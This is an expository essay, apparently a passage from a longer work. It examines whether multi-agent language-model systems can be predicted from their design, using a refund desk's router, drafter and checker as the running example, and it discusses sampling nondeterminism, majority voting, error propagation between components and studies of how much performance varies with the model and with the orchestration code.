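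A checker's behaviour also depends on how the code presents the material to be checked. Labels in a chat model's input mark each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a false statement into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other runs they added an exact copy of the statement, labelled as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 cases in each. In ten combinations, the added copy significantly increased how often the model openly rejected the statement, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the statement when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 93% of cases when the copy was labelled as a user's message.

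The label is not the only cause of the increase, because the original condition contained no second copy. In a further test with one model, Chen and colleagues traced part of the increase to marking the copy off from the surrounding text, even without a label, and the rest to the label. The models often reached the correct answer without mentioning the error, so the results measure open rejection, which is a checker's job, rather than final accuracy. If the refund desk's engineer changed the label on the drafter's proposal, the checker's verdicts might change even though its prompt and the proposal stayed the same.

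These results support a weaker version of the third premise. A role prompt specifies the intended function and often moves the model's behaviour in that direction. But we can't tell from the prompt how far the behaviour will move or what else will change with it, and MAST includes cases in which components depart from their roles altogether.

### What counts as a malfunction

Suppose the policy clearly excludes damage caused by the customer's guests, and the checker approves a refund for the lamp the neighbour's child broke. The server worked, the code sent the right text, and every multiplication inside the model was correct. A technician would find nothing to repair, but the shop would still say the checker had failed.

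The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987, as Vermaas and colleagues report, that whether an artefact malfunctions depends on the intentions of its designers or users. This fits the checker, since the same approval would have been correct at a shop with a more generous policy. In *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Vaesen defends normative statements about artefacts against the view that only people can be subject to norms. On Vaesen's view, we can take "the checker should have rejected this claim" literally, as a statement about the checker.

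Cummins's definition makes malfunction harder to understand. If a part has a function only when it can perform it, a checker that can't recognise invalid claims apparently doesn't have the function of rejecting them, and so can't malfunction by approving them. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that the usual form of this objection is deeply flawed and that Cummins's approach has room for dysfunction. At the refund desk, a checker that catches most invalid claims has the capacity to reject them, so we can call an occasional miss a malfunction. It would be misleading to describe a checker that approves everything as a working checker that malfunctions very often, because it lacks that capacity.

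The table compares the checker with three more familiar parts.

| Part | What fixes its function | What counts as a malfunction | How far its specification reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | its place in the circuit and its rated resistance | a resistance outside the stated tolerance | any circuit within the rated power and temperature |
| Sorting routine | its definition: return the same items in order | an output with items missing or out of order | every list whose items it can compare |
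| Human clerk | the employer's instructions and the clerk's training | a mistake or neglect of duty, by the employer's standards | ordinary cases, with a supervisor for the rest |
| Prompted model | its prompt and what the code does with its output | an output that breaks the shop's rules, even if every computation was correct | in wording, any message; in evidence, the kinds of messages that someone has tested |

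The sorting routine has the widest specification because its definition determines the correct output for every list, even untested ones. The resistor's specification is narrower, but it includes the limits within which it applies. The checker's prompt seems to cover every possible message, but it may not determine the correct verdict for an unusual one, and it doesn't specify where the model becomes unreliable.

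The closest comparison is the clerk, whose instructions are also in ordinary language and also have gaps. But her employer knows a great deal about people, and can expect her to ask about the lamp if the policy is unclear and to do the same arithmetic whatever her favourite colour is. That knowledge may not apply to a language model. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby make a related argument about AI systems that interact socially with people. They argue that the intentional stance credits such systems with too much and the design stance with too little, because the systems behave rationally only within the domain they were designed for, and they propose an intermediate stance. For the checker, though, the immediate difficulty is that nobody has defined the limits of its domain.

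What we count as a malfunction also affects how useful a prediction is. Design-stance predictions assume that nothing malfunctions. This is usually harmless with resistors, because they rarely fail and an engineer can detect failures with a meter. But if every wrong verdict counts as a malfunction, the prediction "the checker will reject invalid claims unless it malfunctions" can't be false and doesn't help anyone predict what the desk will pay. Dennett mentions a device designed to fail after a certain time, so that its failure is part of its proper functioning. Nobody intends the checker's mistakes, but a useful description of the checker would also have to include them in its normal behaviour.

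### What a specification of the checker would contain

A manufacturer's data sheet gives a radio engineer what she needs to know about a resistor. An equivalent document for the checker would first have to specify the exact model version, its settings, the full prompt, and the labels and format in which the code presents each input. The results on names, colours and message labels show that the document should include even details an engineer might consider trivial. If anything on this list changed, the shop would have to repeat its tests before relying on the old figures.

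The document would then have to specify which inputs it covers and the correct verdict for each kind of claim. Part of this is the shop's decision rather than a fact about the model. Until the shop decides whether its policy covers damage by guests, no test can show whether the checker handles the lamp correctly.

It would also need an error profile, which records how often the checker wrongly approves or rejects each kind of claim. A single overall error rate would not be enough, because a checker that handles undelivered parcels perfectly and broken lamps badly could have the same rate as one that is mediocre at both, even though the shop would pay different customers.

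Finally, the document would have to specify the possible outputs and what the code does with any other output. Fixed output formats help, but they have limits. When Yang and colleagues gave their Planner a format with no field for a final answer, it never stated one. But a model that judged a sample of the runs found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them. Between 8% and 17% of all runs with the fixed formats never finished, because the components could not produce valid outputs within the allowed number of attempts.

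An entry in such a document, with invented numbers, might read: "For English messages about a single undelivered item worth up to 100 euros, the checker wrongly approves at most 2% of invalid claims and wrongly rejects at most 5% of valid ones." An engineer could use this statement much as she uses a resistor's rating.

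## Whether random sampling blocks prediction from design

Unlike a resistor, the checker can respond differently to the same input. It may approve a claim today and reject an identical one tomorrow, which is partly why any error figure on its data sheet has to be a rate. Someone could therefore object that we can't predict anything from the refund desk's design, however good its prompts are, because the system picks the models' words at random. Whether this objection holds depends on where the randomness enters and what kinds of error it causes.

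### How scores become a word

A language model does not output a word directly. It computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which consists of words and parts of words called *tokens*. The software running the model then converts the scores into probabilities:

```
probability of word i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all words j of exp(z_j / T)
```

Here `z_i` is the score of word `i`, and `T` is a setting called the *temperature*. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top word gets more of the probability, and raising it narrows them.

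Suppose the checker's vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2 for "approve", 1 for "reject" and 0 for "unsure". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so "approve" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.665.

| Temperature | approve | reject | unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
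| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To draw a word at temperature 1, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "approve" if the number is below 0.665, "reject" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "unsure" otherwise. It then adds the word to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software instead takes the word with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

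An ordinary program usually computes the random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, so reusing the seed produces the same numbers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) replayed whole runs with fixed seeds and got exactly the same output, although they had to modify the server first.

Engineers who rent a model may not control any of this. Anthropic's programming documentation gives a default temperature of 1 and warns that outputs are not fully deterministic even at 0. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

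### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. The best-known explanation of why it often doesn't is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words scores higher. Every later word then depends on the changed text.

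The order of the additions changes because a server handles several customers' requests together, in a *batch*, and groups the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the checker's verdict on a claim can too. Many people had assumed that the order varies because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the cause by repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and getting identical results.

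To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with further improvements.

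Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea, but these modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that a model computed for the same text under different server conditions, such as different batches or reuse of earlier calculations. With one small model, three of the four deterministic configurations tested gave identical scores throughout. With another, all four produced mismatches under every kind of change. Qin and colleagues also built a server that passed all 5,488 comparisons, and proved, under stated assumptions, that its outputs don't depend on such conditions.

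Deterministic modes slow servers down, which has also limited their use. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies mostly used deterministic serving for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than the batch-independent method, and Xin and colleagues got within 4% to 17% of a standard server's time per token. They also found that changing only the load on a standard server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

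Deterministic serving would help the refund desk's engineer with diagnosis. Suppose she resends the lamp message without mentioning the neighbour's child, and the verdict changes. On an ordinary server, either the edit or chance could be the reason, so she would have to send both versions many times and compare the results. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the edit must have caused the change.

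Determinism would not tell her what the checker will output for a message she has never tried. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any text into a short code, are deterministic, but the only practical way to find the code for a new text is to run the function. The definition of determinism that Qin and colleagues use requires only that the same prompt and the same state of the random-number generator give the same output, so a server that always returns the same wrong verdict satisfies it.

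### The argument from random parts

When we predict a system from its design, we assume that each part will perform its function. The objection to the design stance is that we can't assume this of a component model. On this view, performing a function means producing a particular output for each input, and a component model has no such output because the system draws one at random. If the objection is right, we can't predict anything from the design.

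A function need not fix a single output for each input. The function of a die in a board game is to produce each number from one to six equally often. By assuming that two dice will do this, the game's designer can predict that they will total seven in a sixth of all throws. This is a design-stance prediction, and loaded dice could falsify it, just as a broken resistor can falsify an engineer's prediction about a circuit.

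Programmers also use random parts deliberately. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large number is prime by running a calculation on randomly chosen values. A prime always passes, and any other number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round. The chance that a number that isn't prime passes 20 independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. We can therefore predict almost exactly how the program will behave from its design, even though we can't predict which values it will choose.

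Dennett mentioned randomness only briefly in 1971. He argued that the physical stance would work in principle for a chess computer, because quantum effects would cancel out in a digital machine. He made an exception for a computer with a built-in radium "randomizer", whose radioactive decay would amplify those effects, but he didn't extend this exception to the design stance. He also wrote that we can treat chess computers as intentional systems whether or not their operations are determinate.

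Some predictions about the refund desk, such as the 100-euro limit, hold for every possible draw. For most others, we can give at best a probability. That may disappoint the customer with the broken lamp, who wants to know what will happen to one claim, just as it may disappoint a gambler who wants to know the next throw of the dice.

The refund desk differs from dice and the Miller–Rabin test in how we learn the probabilities. We can infer a die's probabilities from its symmetry, and mathematicians have proved the limit of 1/4 for every number that isn't prime. We have no such symmetry or proof for how often the checker will approve an invalid claim, so we have to measure it, and the result is an average over the claims we happened to test.

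### Errors that voting removes

Two very different kinds of checker can have the same average accuracy. Suppose the shop's engineer measures the checker's accuracy as 90%. To improve it, she changes the code to call the checker three times on each claim and use the majority answer.

If each of the three verdicts is correct with probability 0.9 on every claim, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³ = 0.729. The chance that exactly two are correct is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.972, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. More votes would reduce it further.

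But the checker might always be wrong about a tenth of claims, such as those involving damage by guests, and always right about the rest. Its three verdicts on each claim would then be the same, and accuracy would stay at 90% however many votes the engineer added. The table also shows a mixed case.

| Checker | Accuracy of one verdict | Accuracy of majority | Claims with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
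| Right with probability 0.9 on every claim | 90% | 97.2% | 27% |
| Always wrong on 5% of claims, right with probability 0.947 on the rest | 90% | 94.2% | 14% |
| Always wrong on 10% of claims, always right on the rest | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each verdict on a claim has a 0.4 probability of being correct, the majority of three verdicts has a 0.352 probability of being correct.

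Ordinary logs contain only one verdict per claim, so the engineer can't use them to tell these checkers apart. She can tell them apart by running the same claims several times, because only chance variation produces split votes. Averaging removes chance variation but not a consistent error. If she knew that the checker always approves claims for damage by guests, she could send those claims to a member of staff, but the unanimous votes would give her no reason to look for the problem.

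Greedy decoding has much the same effect as voting when the output is a single word, because it picks the most probable word, which a large number of votes would also select. Like voting, it does not correct errors the model makes consistently. With longer outputs the two methods can give different answers, because the most probable first word need not lead to the most probable final answer.

### How much do repeated runs vary?

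Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured chance variation and consistency in AI systems that repair software. Each system consisted of one model and orchestration code that let the model search and edit files. They combined three open models with two sets of orchestration code and tested each combination at two temperatures, one of them zero. They ran every configuration ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

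The share of problems solved varied between runs of the same configuration. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) did not reduce the variation for any configuration, and it lowered one system's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Small differences early in a run had large effects. In two runs at temperature zero, a model produced the same text for 93 tokens, then differed in a phrase about how to start looking for some code. In one run, the model searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. At the refund desk, a one-word verdict leaves much less room for runs to diverge, although a checker that reasons at length before its verdict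 could diverge in the same way.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is small enough that anyone who knew a system's average could predict fairly well how many problems it would solve in a new run. This variation matters more when an engineer wants to know whether a new prompt is better than the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

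Their figures also show that much of the failure depended on the problem rather than on chance. One system solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If it had the same chance on every problem, it would solve 88% at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. The system consistently solved some problems and consistently failed others, as the mixed checker does with claims. Running it again therefore helped, but much less than it would have if every problem had the same chance of being solved.

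### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a design can control chance error. They built a swarm called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error in every thousand moves would be expected to fail after about a thousand.

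MAKER uses a separate call of the same model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The code repeats the call until one answer has `k` more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the call for the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues calculated how reliable this would be before they ran it. They assumed that each vote is correct with probability `p` and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer's lead then rises by one with probability `p` and falls by one otherwise, until it reaches `k` or `-k`. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, and its solution gives the chance of success for one step and for a task of `s` steps:

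```
P(one step correct)    = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
P(all s steps correct) = P(one step correct)^s
```

If `p` is 0.999 and `k` is 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 999³ to 1, or about a billion to one. The chance of any error over a million steps is then about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if one vote in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would be enough for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle.

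To estimate `p`, the researchers tested several models on a random sample of steps with known answers. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. The first vote on each step used a temperature of 0 and the others 0.1. The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicted. The forecast used a measured error rate and the voting rule, and did not depend on how the model might represent the disks.

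MAKER's voting depended on the errors being independent, because a vote fails if the model tends to make the same mistake each time. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as "stochastic redundancy", meaning that it repeats a random process without checking the answer against the rules. Meyerson and colleagues looked for repeated mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times.

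The sample gave good evidence about typical steps but weak evidence about rare ones, because it covered less than 1% of the puzzle's steps. If the model had consistently preferred a wrong answer on 20 steps, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them about five times in six, and even one such step would probably have ruined the run.

Some steps in the full run were unusually difficult, and the researchers found no obvious reason for them. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they print, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when it was at the bottom, and made an illegal move. Two of these answers contained the same move but listed the resulting position differently, so the code counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and extra votes drawn afterwards increased its lead.

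The code also reduced repeated mistakes by discarding any response that was too long or in the wrong format. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. When the researchers accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

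MAKER's success was predictable because the task was unusually favourable. Every step was the same kind, the prompt contained a complete strategy, and the researchers could compute the right answer to any step. They acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, and left for later work tasks that require new ideas.

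The refund desk has fewer of these advantages. Its claims vary much more than the puzzle's moves, and someone has to decide the right verdict for each test case. The engineer could ask staff to judge a few hundred past claims and then run the checker ten times on each. Voting could help with claims where the ten verdicts differ, and she could send staff the kinds of claims where all ten are wrong. But if only one customer in a thousand blames a neighbour's child, her sample may include no such claims.

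## Whether the parts and the wiring predict the whole

Suppose the engineer measures how often the refund desk's router, drafter and checker each make mistakes, and reads in the code how they connect. If she predicts the whole desk's behavior from these two things alone, she is making a *compositional prediction*. Meyerson and colleagues made one for the Towers of Hanoi, but every part of their system did the same job, unlike the parts of the refund desk. The desk's checker also works on what the drafter produces.

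### Chaining the components

Take two components in a row. The first receives an input `x` and outputs a message `z`. The second receives both and outputs a result `y`. The probability of each result is

```
P(y | x) = sum over all messages z of P(y | z, x) × P(z | x)
```

Here `P(z | x)` is the chance that the first component outputs message `z` for this input, and `P(y | z, x)` is the chance that the second component then outputs `y`. We multiply the two for every possible message and add up the products. This is a rule of probability theory, so it holds for any two components. A prediction based on it can be wrong only if its input probabilities are wrong.

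Suppose the engineer's tests on valid claims gave these invented figures. The router labels 95% of the claims correctly, and the drafter proposes the right sum for 90% of those it receives. The checker approves 98% of the right sums and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. If all the sums are below the 100-euro limit, the desk's results are:

```
right sum paid = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838
wrong sum paid = 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019
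sent to staff  = 1 - 0.838 - 0.019  = 0.143
```

The desk should therefore pay 83.8% of valid claims correctly and 1.9% wrongly. The engineer can also see why claims will reach the staff. Of the 143 in every thousand that do, 50 are there because of the router, 17 because the checker rejected a right sum, and 76 because it caught a wrong one. A perfect drafter would cut the 143 to 69, while a perfect router would cut it only to 98.

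### Errors that two components share

The figure of 80% for the checker depends on which wrong sums the engineer showed it. She might have taken a sample of claims, put a wrong sum into each and counted the rejections. But at the refund desk, the checker sees the drafter's own mistakes, which may fall on particular kinds of claims. Suppose the claims divide like this:

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Drafter proposes a wrong sum | Checker rejects a wrong sum |
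|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 5% of the time | always |
| Unusual | 20% | 30% of the time | never |

The drafter still gets 10% of all claims wrong, with 4 percentage points coming from ordinary claims and 6 from unusual ones. The checker still rejects 80% of the errors that the engineer spread evenly over the sample. But it rejects only 40% of the drafter's own errors, because it misses the 60% that are on unusual claims. The desk therefore pays a wrong sum on 5.7% of valid claims (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60), three times the forecast.

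Both of the engineer's measurements were accurate, but she used one average for the checker where the formula requires `P(y | z, x)`, which depends on the claim as well as the proposed sum. If she had measured the drafter and the checker separately for each kind of claim, the formula would have given 5.7%, but she would have needed to know which kinds to separate. It is simpler to test the checker on wrong sums that the drafter actually produced.

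If the drafter and the checker are the same model with different prompts, they are likely to share blind spots, since they will often misjudge the same claims. Models from different companies may share blind spots too, because the companies train on much of the same public text.

### Near-decomposability

The social scientist Herbert Simon described the general condition for studying parts separately in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

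His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. We can ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes. Over a day, we need the other rooms' average temperatures, but not those of their individual cubicles.

The refund desk comes close to this. The drafter may produce a long chain of reasoning, but the code passes only `amount` to the checker. The engineer can therefore test the checker on a range of amounts without knowing how the drafter reached them.

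If the code also passed on the drafter's explanation, her job would be much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens, so nobody can measure the checker's response to each. She would have to group the messages, for example into explanations of right sums and explanations of wrong ones. This works only if all the messages in a group affect the checker in nearly the same way. The checker might approve a wrong sum if the explanation is confident but reject it if the explanation is hesitant, and Chen and colleagues found that even the label on a statement can change whether a model rejects it.

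Shared training can also link two components, even when no messages pass between them. Two perfectly insulated rooms will still overheat together if their thermostats have the same fault. A narrow connection, such as a single sum, therefore protects against dependence created by messages but not by shared training.

### Changes that spread and biases that appear in groups

Near-decomposability is harder to achieve in model-directed systems. Anthropic's engineers remark that small changes to their lead agent can change the subagents unpredictably. The lead agent writes the subagents' prompts, so a change to it can turn every subagent into a different component whose error profile nobody has measured.

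In the engineers' example, the lead agent at first wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. They also added rules about effort to the lead agent's prompt, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. These measures make the subagents' inputs more uniform, which should also make their behaviour easier to predict. The engineers' remark about unpredictable changes is based on observation and doesn't include measurements of how often such changes happen or how large they are.

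In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which groups of language models played a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and scored points if they picked the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to agree on a name. Some groups settled on a particular name much more often than chance would explain, even when the individual agents had shown no preference for it.

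An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent with no history picks A or B equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that picked A switches with probability 0.6, but one that picked B switches with probability 0.4. Before each mismatch, one agent of the pair uses B. Afterward, an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 agents do, so the group drifts toward B. Someone who tested only the agents' first choices would find no bias, but also testing their choices after a mismatch would reveal it and make the drift predictable.

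A group bias of this kind therefore doesn't rule out compositional prediction, but it shows that a component's profile must cover the situations the other components will put it in. At the refund desk, each model sees a claim once and keeps no memory of it, so the engineer has few such situations to consider. In a swarm whose components talk for many rounds, the number of possible histories grows with every message.

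### Predicting success without running the system

Engineers rarely attempt calculations like the one for the refund desk. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of multi-agent systems as still largely trial and error. Some researchers have instead trained programs to predict whether a system will succeed, given its wiring and prompts.

*GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest test of this idea, FLORA-Bench. It contains nearly 600,000 pairs of a workflow and a task, each marked as a success or a failure. The tasks come from well-known tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Two automatic design programs, G-Designer and AFLOW, generated the workflows, which have about six components on average. Every component used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers removed tasks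 with success rates above 90% or below 10%, since their outcomes would be too easy to predict.

Their predictors are *graph neural networks*, programs that learn from diagrams of connected points. Each point is a component, which starts with a list of numbers representing its prompt. The predictor repeatedly updates each component's numbers using the numbers of the components that send it messages. It then combines the results into one description of the workflow, adds a description of the task and outputs a prediction, without ever calling the component models.

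The predictions were right 78% of the time on average, with averages from 64% to 86% for the different sets of tasks and workflows. This accuracy is useful, but the test was easier than it may seem. The general-knowledge data pair each of 2,400 tasks with every workflow, and the researchers held back a random tenth of the pairs for testing. The predictor had therefore almost always seen both the task and the workflow before, though not together. It could do well by learning which tasks are hard and which workflows are good, without learning how the parts of a workflow interact.

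Accuracy was much lower in new conditions. A predictor trained on workflows from one design program and tested on workflows from the other was right 48% to 68% of the time. When the subject changed, such as from general knowledge to programming, the predictor was in some cases right about a third of the time. That is worse than tossing a coin, perhaps because the share of successes differs between subjects.

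Zhang, Hou and colleagues also repeated part of the test with four different models as the components, and accuracy stayed above 80%. However, they trained a new predictor for each model, so the experiment shows that the method works for several models, but not that a predictor trained on one model's results works for another's.

Guan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *GLOW*, added a small language model that reads a description of the workflow. They first trained it to answer questions about diagrams, such as which components can reach which others. GLOW's predictions were right between 64.4% and 87.0% of the time on the FLORA-Bench sets, about 1.5 points better on average than the best earlier predictor. Removing the graph network lowered accuracy by one to four points. A language model of the same size that only read the workflow and the task as text did about as well as the graph networks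 alone. Guan and colleagues did not include transfer to new subjects or models among their research questions.

These predictors are already good enough for a rough search through many designs. When GLOW replaced real runs in AFLOW's workflow search, the search took 98.7% less time, and the resulting workflows scored 0.031 lower on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer who only wants to discard bad candidates can tolerate many wrong predictions. The refund desk's engineer would gain less, because she has one design and no table of past results for hundreds of similar ones. If she built such a table, she would probably have to rebuild it after changing the model.

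A third approach is to look for general rules about which arrangements suit which tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of swarm across 180 configurations. On a financial analysis test, a swarm with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning test in which each step depended on the last, every kind of swarm did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A statistical model fitted to the results accounted for about half the variation in performance and correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

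A designer can apply the rule about dependent steps in advance. But the statistical model's inputs include how much work the agents duplicate and how far errors spread among them. The researchers measured these by running the systems, so the 87% is not the success rate of a forecast from the design alone.

### Wiring or budget?

A swarm may do better than a single model simply because it does more computing. When Anthropic analysed its systems' performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

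On an internal test, Anthropic's swarm did 90.2% better than a single agent. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use only about four times as many. The gain may come from the extra tokens as much as from how the swarm divides the work. Anthropic writes that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

Fan and colleagues propose dividing the swarm's performance by the best performance a single agent can reach with the same budget. A ratio above 1 would mean the collaboration itself helps. An engineer who has seen only comparisons with unequal budgets could easily overestimate how much the wiring improves performance.

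Token use is also of limited help for prediction, because in a model-directed system nobody knows it until the run ends. The relationship between token use and success can even reverse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared solved and failed runs on software problems that used the same model and the same orchestration code. The typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much generated text as the typical solved one. A system may use more tokens because it is searching more thoroughly or because it is stuck.

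### How to divide the variation

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how much a result depends on the model and how much on the orchestration code, which in these studies includes the prompts and tools that come with it. They run several models with several versions of the code and split the differences in the scores into parts:

```
score = overall average + model effect + code effect
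        + interaction + deviation of this run
```

The *model effect* is a model's average score over all versions of the code, minus the overall average. The *code effect* is the same difference for a version of the code, averaged over all models. The *interaction* is what is left of a pairing's average score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. The researchers square each part, add up the squares over all the runs and report each sum as a share of the total.

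The interaction between model and code matters most for compositional prediction. Suppose model A scores 70 with the first version of the code and 60 with the second, and model B scores 60 with the first. If there is no interaction, the other three scores predict that model B will score 50 with the second version. But it might score 70 because the second version happens to suit it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, therefore treats performance as a property of the pairing rather than of the model.

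*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models with five versions of the code on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks ranged from calculating risk scores to resolving insurance denials in a browser. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the code for 12%, the interaction between model and code for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

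Much of the code's effect came from whether the system submitted an answer. With the same model, the share of runs that submitted an answer on the calculation and record-search tasks differed by up to 54 percentage points between versions of the code. On questions that every version answered, scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points.

Wang and colleagues also built their own orchestration code, with features they could switch off one at a time. Without the planning feature, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.18 to about zero, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's did not change. An engineer who tested only with Qwen would have concluded that the feature was safe to remove. In another test, the code hid the tools behind a search function and required a special command to use them. The models found the tools but then tried to call them directly by name, which the code rejected. This happened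 in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies from the same year give very different shares. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models with three versions of the code on 100 software problems, twice each. Changing the code produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Dan and colleagues also tested three models with three versions of the code on software problems. The code explained 0.3% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

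The table gives the shares from these studies. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published results to make the studies easier to compare.

| Study | What the shares describe | Model | Code | Interaction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | average scores in each run | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% repeated runs |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | average score of each pairing | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separated |
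| Dan and colleagues | single attempts, solved or failed | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 32% task, 65% remainder |
| Dan and colleagues | average score of each pairing | 80% | 9% | 11% | not separated |

The third and fourth rows describe the same experiment. Across single attempts, most of the variation in success comes from the task and from what happens in that particular run, so the model and the code explain only a little of it. Averaging over 642 tasks removes most of this variation, so the model and the code explain a much larger share of what is left. The code's share rises from 0.3% to 9%, close to the 12% that Wang and colleagues found.

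A difference that matters in practice can therefore account for a share of only 0.3%. One of the three models, Inkling, solved 84.1% of the tasks with one version of the code and 91.6% with another, so the better version almost halved its failures. For the other two models, the best and worst versions differed by less than two points. All three models solved most of the tasks, so the code also had little room to improve their scores.

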